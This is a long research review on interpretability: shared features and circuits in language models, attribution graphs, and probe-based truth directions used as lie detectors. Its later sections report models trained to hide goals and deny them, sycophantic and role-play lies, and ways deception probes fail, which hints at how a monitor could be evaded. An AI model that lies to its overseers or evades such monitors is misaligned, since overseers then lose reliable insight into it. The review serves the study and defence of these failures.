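Marks and colleagues used feature rankings to compare four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They found similar circuits for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like does") and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have"). In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the intervening phrase begins and ends. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause had less in common with the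 circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside the relative clause.

This is more specific than an overlap between heads, because the shared parts have recognisable meanings. However, Marks and colleagues deliberately kept the relative-clause circuits they interpreted small, and these had a faithfulness of only 0.21 in each model. The features outside these circuits could be more or less similar than those inside.

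### Grammar in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model. They also trained a separate linear probe to detect each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, in each language. For each probe, they kept the 32 features that had the largest effect on it.

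The top features for a concept had an intersection over union of up to 50% across languages. For two lists of 32, that would be about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested these features by removing all those that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama, this lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. A small set of shared features therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

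They also measured overlap between different concepts, which helps to rule out features that matter for any grammatical question. This overlap averaged 13.9% and was highest where one would expect, such as between singular and masculine (40.6%), which many languages mark with a single ending. These figures cover only the multilingual features, so they aren't directly comparable with the 50%, but they suggest that most of the sharing between languages is specific to a concept.

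The main weakness is that the ranking measures effects on a probe, and a probe can use information that the model ignores. Brinkmann and colleagues addressed this with a translation experiment, in which changing the same features altered the grammar of the model's output. That experiment is better evidence that the model uses the features, although it covered only four languages and some changes pushed features well beyond their normal range.

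### Three kinds of spatial reasoning

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower feature overlap between three families of spatial questions. One family asked where one object was relative to another, one asked which way someone was facing after a series of turns, and one asked which coordinates resulted from a series of moves. In Qwen and Llama models tested in English, Chinese and Arabic, 12–18% of the spatial features overlapped between families.

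An and colleagues conclude that the models have no unified representation of space, but I think the result is weaker than that. They trained SAEs at the layers where probes worked best for each family, and they don't specify in the main text whether the families shared a dictionary. If the dictionaries were separate, their features would have no natural correspondence, so any overlap would depend on how the researchers matched them.

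The models were also bad at questions about turns. The instruction-tuned Qwen model answered only 28% of the English ones correctly, which is near chance, compared with 62% of those about coordinates and 49% of those about relative position. Probes found almost no trace of which way someone was facing. If the model doesn't represent this in a usable way, low overlap with the turn questions is weak evidence that successful spatial computations use different features.

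The ablation results don't resolve this. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on turns, while removing other features had a negligible effect. The 29% must be a relative drop, from 28% to about 20%, since accuracy on turns was never above 28%. Even before the ablation, the model was hardly doing better than guessing on turns.

The comparison between languages is more useful. An and colleagues found some overlap between languages when they ranked features by how often they were active, but substantially less when they ranked them by causal contribution. They attribute this to the model reaching similar answers by different internal routes in each language. But accuracy also differed between languages, so some of the difference in features may reflect failures in one of them. On relative position, for example, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored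 49% in English and 31% in Arabic.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a state but not the step that produced it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate an MLP block. It takes the block's input $x$ and approximates the block's output $y$ with a few active features:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Here $a$ holds the feature activations, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. A feature at one layer of the transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

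They then build an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrives at its next token on one prompt:

1. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's approximations, and add the errors back so that every activation on this prompt is exactly right.
2. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their actual values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.
3. Draw an edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ with the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges.
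4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Test the remaining explanation by changing features in the original model.

If two families produce similar graphs, they share both features and the connections between them. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have since re-implemented the method, including for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

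### Addition in a citation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "36+59=", it reports one group of features that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. The second group includes a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5.

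The same feature was active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the end of an interval that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

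To test whether the model used the feature there, Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the explanation predicts, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence for this example, because most kinds of damage would not produce that particular wrong answer.

The sum and the citation share an addition step, but not their whole mechanism. For the citation, the model has to identify the journal and retrieve the year it began before the addition features can act. The steps after the addition can differ too. "(4 + 5) * 3" also shares the addition step, but there the features for 4 + 5 both promote the answer "9" and feed other features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

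### Antonyms in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had a similar structure. Some features represented the idea of an antonym, some represented smallness, and others tracked the language of the answer.

They tested each part by swapping in features from a different prompt. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the prompt's language in all three cases. Replacing the features for smallness with English features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

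Together these swaps are much better evidence than overlap, because features from English had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features changed the answer only once they reached about four times their normal activation, and the main experiment used six times. At such strengths, an intervention may activate pathways that ordinary prompts do not.

As in the spatial study, the amount of sharing depended on the ranking. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after minor nodes were removed. Neither number is an estimate of how much the languages share overall, because the researchers chose these features for looking multilingual.

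A broader measurement compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. A paragraph and its translation activated more of the same features than two unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Many multilingual features also had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

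### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The examples therefore show that such sharing exists, but not how common it is.

The largest gap concerns attention. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the antonym example, the link from "antonym" to "large" seems to run through attention, so it was missing from the graph. In an example closer to date comparisons, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with three years as options. The graph for the answer "B" showed a feature for text following "(B)" but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

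Graphs for date and height questions might look alike for the same reason, if they show how the model produces "yes" but omit the comparison. One remedy is to test the heads' queries and keys directly, as in the work on filter heads. Another is to extend the graph, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does by adding an explanation of attention patterns in terms of features.

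A cross-layer transcoder may also compute the answer through different steps than the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes logical functions. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. As a result, two families that use different intermediate steps could appear to share the same one-step connections.

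Interventions in the original model can reveal such errors. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the transcoder-based version, then compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. Long paths in a graph therefore need more testing than short ones. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with separate transcoders for each layer, which cannot skip layers in this way.

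### One representation, several features

Even an accurate dictionary can make one shared representation look like two. Suppose a model represents "the first item is less" along a direction $u$ for both dates and heights. The state also contains $t_1$ for questions about dates or $t_2$ for questions about heights. All three directions are orthogonal unit vectors.

A dictionary could describe the date state $u + t_1$ with two features, each with an activation of 1. The activations sum to 2, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. It could also use one feature for "the first date is earlier", with the direction $(u + t_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

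Training can therefore favour separate features for "earlier date" and "lesser height". Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and it is more likely in larger dictionaries, which have room for more specific features. The two families would then share no features, even though the model uses $u$ in both. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound.

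Researchers can detect this in two ways. They can compare the features' directions, which in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain $u$. They can also swap the features by removing "earlier date" from a date question and adding "lesser height" at the same strength. If later components use only $u$, the answer won't change.

Another form of the problem is *absorption*. Suppose the dictionary has a general feature for $u$, which is active for heights, prices and weights, as well as the specific feature for earlier dates. On date questions, the specific feature already supplies $u$, so the general one stays inactive and dates look like an exception. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring the state's projection onto the general feature's direction instead of relying on the feature's activation. In the date state, the projection $u \cdot (u + t_1)$ is 1, even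 though the activation is zero. They can then patch along $u$ to test whether the answer depends on it.

### Several representations, one feature

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer a shared mechanism from a shared feature. A feature for "this is a comparison" might be active for both dates and heights, and removing it might impair both comparisons, even though it doesn't represent the result of either. Lindsey and colleagues found many such features in their addition graphs. Some represented only that the prompt involved maths, and others made any number more likely. The model depends on these features, but they don't explain how it computes the right number.

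Pairs of prompts with opposite answers usually reveal such a feature. Both prompts in a pair are comparisons, so the feature's activation hardly changes between them, and its indirect effect is close to zero. An analysis that sets features to zero on single prompts would rank it much higher.

A dictionary may also be too small to distinguish "earlier" from "shorter", even if the model does. A single feature then covers both, and the difference between them is left in the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary might separate them. Another test is to patch the feature's value from a height question into a date question, and the reverse. Both patches should work if the two families use the same representation.

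Even a well-defined feature can matter for different reasons in different prompts. One of the features that helped the model name the capital of Texas responds to text about Texan law and government. The legal part of its meaning was irrelevant to naming the capital but could matter in other prompts. To find out which part matters in each family, researchers have to trace what the feature affects downstream.

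### Errors the dictionary cannot explain

The reconstruction error may contain the information that two families share or that separates them. Marks and colleagues include error terms in their circuits alongside the features, so they can see from the ranking whether the errors matter. When they removed the residual-stream error terms, the circuits became much less faithful, so the features alone were not enough to explain the behaviour.

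The error can also be larger in one family than in another, which would make the families seem less alike. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English text, so they checked that the SAEs also reconstructed other languages well. A more direct test is to patch only the error term from the source prompt into the base prompt. If the answer changes, the dictionary is missing something relevant, and the amount of overlap between its features cannot settle whether the families share a mechanism.

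### Different runs, different features

Dictionaries trained on the same model can differ because training starts from random values. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M with six random seeds. The paper's attribution graphs describe how features in one layer affect features in the next.

Li first paired each feature in one run with at most one feature in another. With these pairs, one run's graph reconstructed only 22% of the other's, measured by squared entries. Allowing each feature to correspond to a combination of several features from the other run raised this to 57%. Much of the structure was therefore common to both runs but divided into different features. If researchers trained one dictionary on dates and another on heights, they might find little overlap between the dictionaries'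 features even if the model treated both families identically.

When comparing two families, researchers should use the same dictionary for both, repeat the comparison with several seeds, and report only the results that recur. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with four seeds. They treated individual features as particular to one run and drew conclusions only from results that replicated.

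### Graphs decided by small margins

Li also found that small changes often determine which features appear in a graph. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 0.51 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.50, although no score changed by more than 0.02.

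Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change in activations. A standard attribution graph leaves out these changes because it holds the set of active features fixed. In one pair of SAEs, the graph's typical prediction error was 74% of the size of the true change. When Li used the predicted scores to reselect the active features, the error fell to 12%.

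But the corrected graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting what the model would do. On subject–verb agreement, its average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the difference. Many of the switches therefore change how the dictionary describes the state but have little effect on the model's answer.

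A cutoff could also distort a comparison between families. If a feature scores 0.51 on date questions and 0.49 on height questions, and the cutoff is 0.50, a list of active features would include it for dates but not for heights, even though the scores are nearly equal. It is safer to compare the scores, including those just below the cutoff, and to measure effects by rerunning the original model.

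The problem was much smaller for SAEs without a cutoff of this kind. In the one pair that kept every positive score, the standard graph's error was 7.5%. Li did not test the transcoders used for Claude. Their activations also jump at a threshold, so they might have similar problems, but it's not clear how large these would be.

### Whether the model needs the features

Liu and Deng tested individual features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used only the weights to select features that should promote a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, removing such a feature changed the score of its main word more than removing a comparable control feature did. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. However, they tested each feature on the prompt that activated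 it most strongly, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, asked whether such results depend on the dictionary. They studied features that respond to a single word, because these are easy to match between dictionaries. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, removing these features lowered the corresponding word's score significantly more than removing control features did.

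The results varied between types of dictionary, even for the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one type and in 18 of 25 with another. The word kept roughly its original rank after 91% of removals with the first type and 68% with the second. In the dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, this figure was 96% to 98%, so other features seem to supply much of the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher figures mainly to how the dictionaries were trained, but the models also differed and may be partly responsible.

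As with backup heads, a feature that seems unnecessary for heights may be one of several that carry the same information. Researchers can check this by removing similar features together, using control groups of the same size, and repeating the test with another type of dictionary.

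## Truth directions as a claim of sharing tested on new families

Since 2023, researchers have tested, on one family of statements after another, the claim that language models have a truth direction shared across topics, along which true statements separate from false ones. Such a direction could serve as a lie detector, because a monitor could use it to check whether a model represents its own answer as false in its activations.

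Most of this work uses probes, so transfer usually means that a probe fitted on one family of statements can classify those in another. This is weaker evidence of sharing than flipping the model's answer would be. The usual score is again the AUC-ROC, which runs from 0 (a fully reversed ranking) through 0.5 (chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking).

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and read the activations at the final full stop. In the two larger models (13 and 70 billion parameters), probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

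They also intervened. Their prompts asked the model to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", and they added the direction to the states at the end of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. Difference-of-means directions had these effects on the Spanish statements in the 13-billion-parameter model:

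| Direction fitted on | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The direction in the last row comes from texts that make no factual claim and end in either a likely or an unlikely word. As a probe, it does worse than chance on some families where true statements tend to be improbable, so it is not a truth direction. Intervening on it probably works here because truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95 in the largest model). In the negated versions the correlation is −0.89, so intervening on those would better test whether a direction carries truth or probability.

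### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had shown in 2023 that truth probes trained without negated statements failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the state at the end of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones.

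For example, let $\mu = 0$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A difference of means on affirmative statements then gives the direction $(1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$, with these projections:

| Statement | Truth | State | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −2.24 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −1.34 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 1.34 |

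The probe ranks the negated statements in the wrong order. Fitting it on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity parts and gives $(1, 0)$, which ranks all four statements correctly.

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the projection of a true negated statement has the sign of $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, so the sign depends on which direction is stronger. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the stronger direction changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%, and probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC-ROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 12 the two directions were about equal, and in the middle layers $t_G$ was stronger and the probes transferred to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture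 describes one stage of the computation, since Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers might represent something like close association, as between "Paris" and "France". This would correlate with truth in affirmative statements, so a direction that tracked it would transfer from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words even if the model did not represent truth.

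Bürger and colleagues built a detector on the general direction, and it correctly classified 94% of statements on held-out topics. On role-play scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But its accuracy was only 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", a type absent from its training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also reports transfer to both "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, with better results for "and" on several topics.

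### Counting, arithmetic and ethics

Poulis and colleagues next tested harder statements. A probe trained on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those longer lists scored 0.82. The model's state therefore contained some information about whether the longer claims were true, but not along the first probe's direction.

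The truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable in later layers than the truth of simple facts, which suggests a different computation. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on the sums scored 0.96 on average on factual statements. This pattern fits separate mechanisms with a common output better than a single mechanism, although nobody traced the components that produce that output.

Other researchers have used geometry to argue that truth has no common direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes from different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes. But cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally, including those along which the states hardly vary. If all states lie along the first axis, the probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ give identical scores, although their cosine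 similarity is −0.8.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. A probe that agrees with the test family's own, nearly perfect probe is bound to do well on that data, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure also cannot predict transfer to an unseen family, because fitting that family's probe requires labelled examples.

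Their transfer results are more informative. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four but failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.55.

In one of these, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because they went against the user's expectation. A probe that tracks factual truth should fail on those labels, so only the first failure is clear evidence against a general truth direction.

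A single probe trained on all the families together did well on all of them, so one direction can separate true from false statements in every family. But that direction need not be a representation the families share. For example, if true and false statements separate along the first axis in one family and along the second in another, the direction $(1, 1)$ classifies both.

### Obedience and role-play

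A probe can also transfer because every family contains the same correlate of truth. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about geography, science or history transferred perfectly between all three, but acknowledges that the probes may have learned the prompt template the three topics shared.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such correlates in eight earlier probes. They had models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and as an ordinary assistant. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. The table gives the AUC-ROC for four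 of the earlier probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
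| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes in the table largely tracked obedience when it conflicted with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. Truth and obedience therefore conflicted in its training data, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is better evidence for a general truth representation, because the training data covered only cities, translations and chemical symbols, and included none of the characters.

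A truth direction can also stop working on some questions over a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. Their training data included prompts that declared an "opposite day", so that the direction would not simply follow the expected answer. They then replayed a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The direction still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it ranked the false answers above the true ones.

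The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while on general questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. When a script had the model argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the projections switched depending on which side it was arguing. The direction seems to have followed what was true according to the role the model was playing. The test by von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, so it does not show whether their probe would avoid this problem.

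### Lies that models learn in training

In the role-play experiments, a prompt induces the false answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit, such as treating the user as female, and to deny it when asked. To check that the models held the beliefs, they read the models' written reasoning and gave some models new tasks, such as translations whose grammar depended on the user's gender.

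| Detector | Accuracy, prompted and trained lies | AUC-ROC, prompted and trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. The first probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC-ROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. The low accuracy was partly due to the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text.

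To separate the effect of training from the kind of lie, they also prompted models without that training to hide the same belief about gender. The first probe did poorly there too, so it had not generalised to this kind of lie, whether trained or prompted. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop.

### The case for a general representation

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with more varied training data. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families. Roughly half of the transcripts contained a falsehood, which a reader could nearly always identify from the text or from common knowledge. They tested the probes on lies that the transcript does not reveal. All four types of probe reached at least 0.98 on false answers that models developed in China gave to politically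 sensitive questions, except in the smallest model.

They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The best type of probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe separated them with an AUC-ROC of 0.995, which no feature of the visible text could explain.

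This is strong evidence that a model's state has something in common across very different lies. It does not show that the lies share a mechanism, and one comparison suggests that they share an output instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how strongly they favoured admitting the lie over denying it. Across the eight models, this score had a median AUC-ROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe may therefore read a late signal that also feeds the model's answer to that question, and different lies could produce that signal through different mechanisms. The probe was a small transformer that read many layers and positions, so its success is not evidence for a single direction.

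### The case against

After removing the directions that worked on all or several of their families, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked on only one family. These could be representations specific to that family or correlates of its dataset.

Steering gave some evidence that models use the specific directions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These are small changes, about 5% and 7% in the odds. Testing on factual questions also gives an advantage to directions fitted on facts, so the result is only weak evidence that the general direction is not used to produce answers.

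Other experiments have also found that a direction can detect well without having a strong causal effect. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark fitted one direction on "larger than" statements and another on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The second was better at classifying Spanish translations, but its effect in making the model treat false statements as true was 0.26, compared with 0.71 for the first. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a dissociation between detecting deception and controlling it. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

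Training can also change how much the families share. In Ying and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend separate probes for different kinds of deception. A universal probe improved the AUC-ROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper estimate because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

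### Monitors and unseen families

For a monitor, the relevant sample size is the number of families, not the number of transcripts. If a monitor works on all five families in a test, the 95% upper bound on the share of families where it fails would be 45%, even if those five were a random sample of the families it will be used on. With 20 families, the bound would be 14%. New kinds of lie are unlikely to be a random sample, especially if developers train models in ways that happen to reward evading the monitor.

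Developers can learn more from a held-out family by choosing one where rival explanations make different predictions. A single family in which truth and obedience conflict was enough to show that a probe tracks obedience. Dozens of extra topics would not have shown this, because the true answers would have been the obedient ones in all of them.

Researchers should also set the threshold before the test. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the code for an earlier deception probe. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers the probe caught, at a 1% false-positive rate, from at least 96% to 73.2%.

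The held-out lies need reliable labels as well. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on three kinds of lie excluded from training, including false claims of ignorance when a user states a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in existing data of that sort. A low score could therefore mean that the probe missed lies or that some answers labelled as lies were not.

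Even correct labels may hold only in some contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe detected 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When it described a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when serving free customers. If so, the probe was correct, but an auditor who tested only free-customer prompts would still have missed the goal.

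## A worked assessment from the first patch to the final claim

Most studies of truth directions tested transfer without tracing the components responsible for it. The example below follows a single direction from the first patch to the final claim. The example and its figures are invented, but the published studies it mentions are real.

A model reads two items and says whether the "first" or the "second" is greater. There are three input families:

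| Family | Items | Question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83 and 47 | Which is greater? | Which is smaller? |
| Dates | 1983 and 1947 | Which is later? | Which is earlier? |
| Weights | 2 kg and 900 g | Which is heavier? | Which is lighter? |

Researchers should first check that the model can answer all of these questions. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that two models represented numbers, times and spatial quantities on similar logarithmic scales, but compared times and spatial quantities no better than chance. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B, with the best prompts, correctly answered about 75% of questions about who was born or died first, but only 56% of questions about which place had the higher latitude. Steering along a direction that predicts latitude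 changed the answers only slightly more than steering along a random direction did, and such a weak effect is hard to interpret when the model is nearly guessing.

### The first patches

The researchers fit a direction on number questions and patch along it between prompts with opposite answers. They then do the same on dates and weights without refitting it. These are the average changes in log odds:

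| Family | Direction | Whole state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3.2 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Dates | 2.8 | 3.8 | 74% |
| Weights | 2.6 | 3.7 | 70% |

Random directions change the log odds by only 0.1. No learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, so there is no excess effect to explain.

Suppose "first" leads "second" by 2.0 in log odds on a number question, or about 7 to 1. The patch changes this to −1.2, or about 3 to 1 in favour of "second", so the answer flips. If the lead had been 5.0, the same shift would have left the answer unchanged. Accuracy would miss that effect, so it is better to report the change in log odds as well.

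Each patch takes its value from a prompt in the same family as the one it changes. A further test is to insert a value from a number question into a weight question. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) show in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* that directions and values can transfer differently. They gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple, and presented each as either definite or an unverified rumour. Models followed the definite claims more often.

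Shih and colleagues tried to close this gap on questions about materials by exchanging values between the two kinds of prompt. Closing the gap completely would mean that the model followed both kinds of claim equally often. The exchange closed 57% of the gap along directions fitted on materials, but only 9% along directions fitted on colours. However, values from colour questions closed 68% when the researchers inserted them along the directions for materials. Average values worked about as well as individual ones, so the exchange may have transferred little more than "high authority" or "low authority".

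In the invented example, the direction transfers well, but it could represent either the comparison or the answer, since "first" is the right answer whenever the first item is greater.

### Reversing the question

To separate the two, the researchers patch from a question about the greater item into a question about the smaller one. They need two kinds of pair:

| Source prompt | Base prompt | If the direction holds the comparison | If it holds the answer word |
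|---|---|---|---|
| 83 and 47, greater? ("first") | 47 and 83, smaller? ("first") | Changes to "second" | Stays "first" |
| 83 and 47, greater? ("first") | 83 and 47, smaller? ("second") | Stays "second" | Changes to "first" |

In the first pair, the prompts have the same answer but opposite comparisons. If the direction holds the comparison, the patch makes the rest of the model compute as if the first item were greater. The question in the base prompt is which item is smaller, so the answer becomes "second". In the second pair, the comparison is the same and only the answer differs, so a patch that carries the comparison doesn't change the base prompt's answer.

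Each explanation predicts a change in exactly one pair, so a direction that has no effect on reversed questions fits neither explanation. A direction that mixes the comparison with the answer should have some effect in both pairs.

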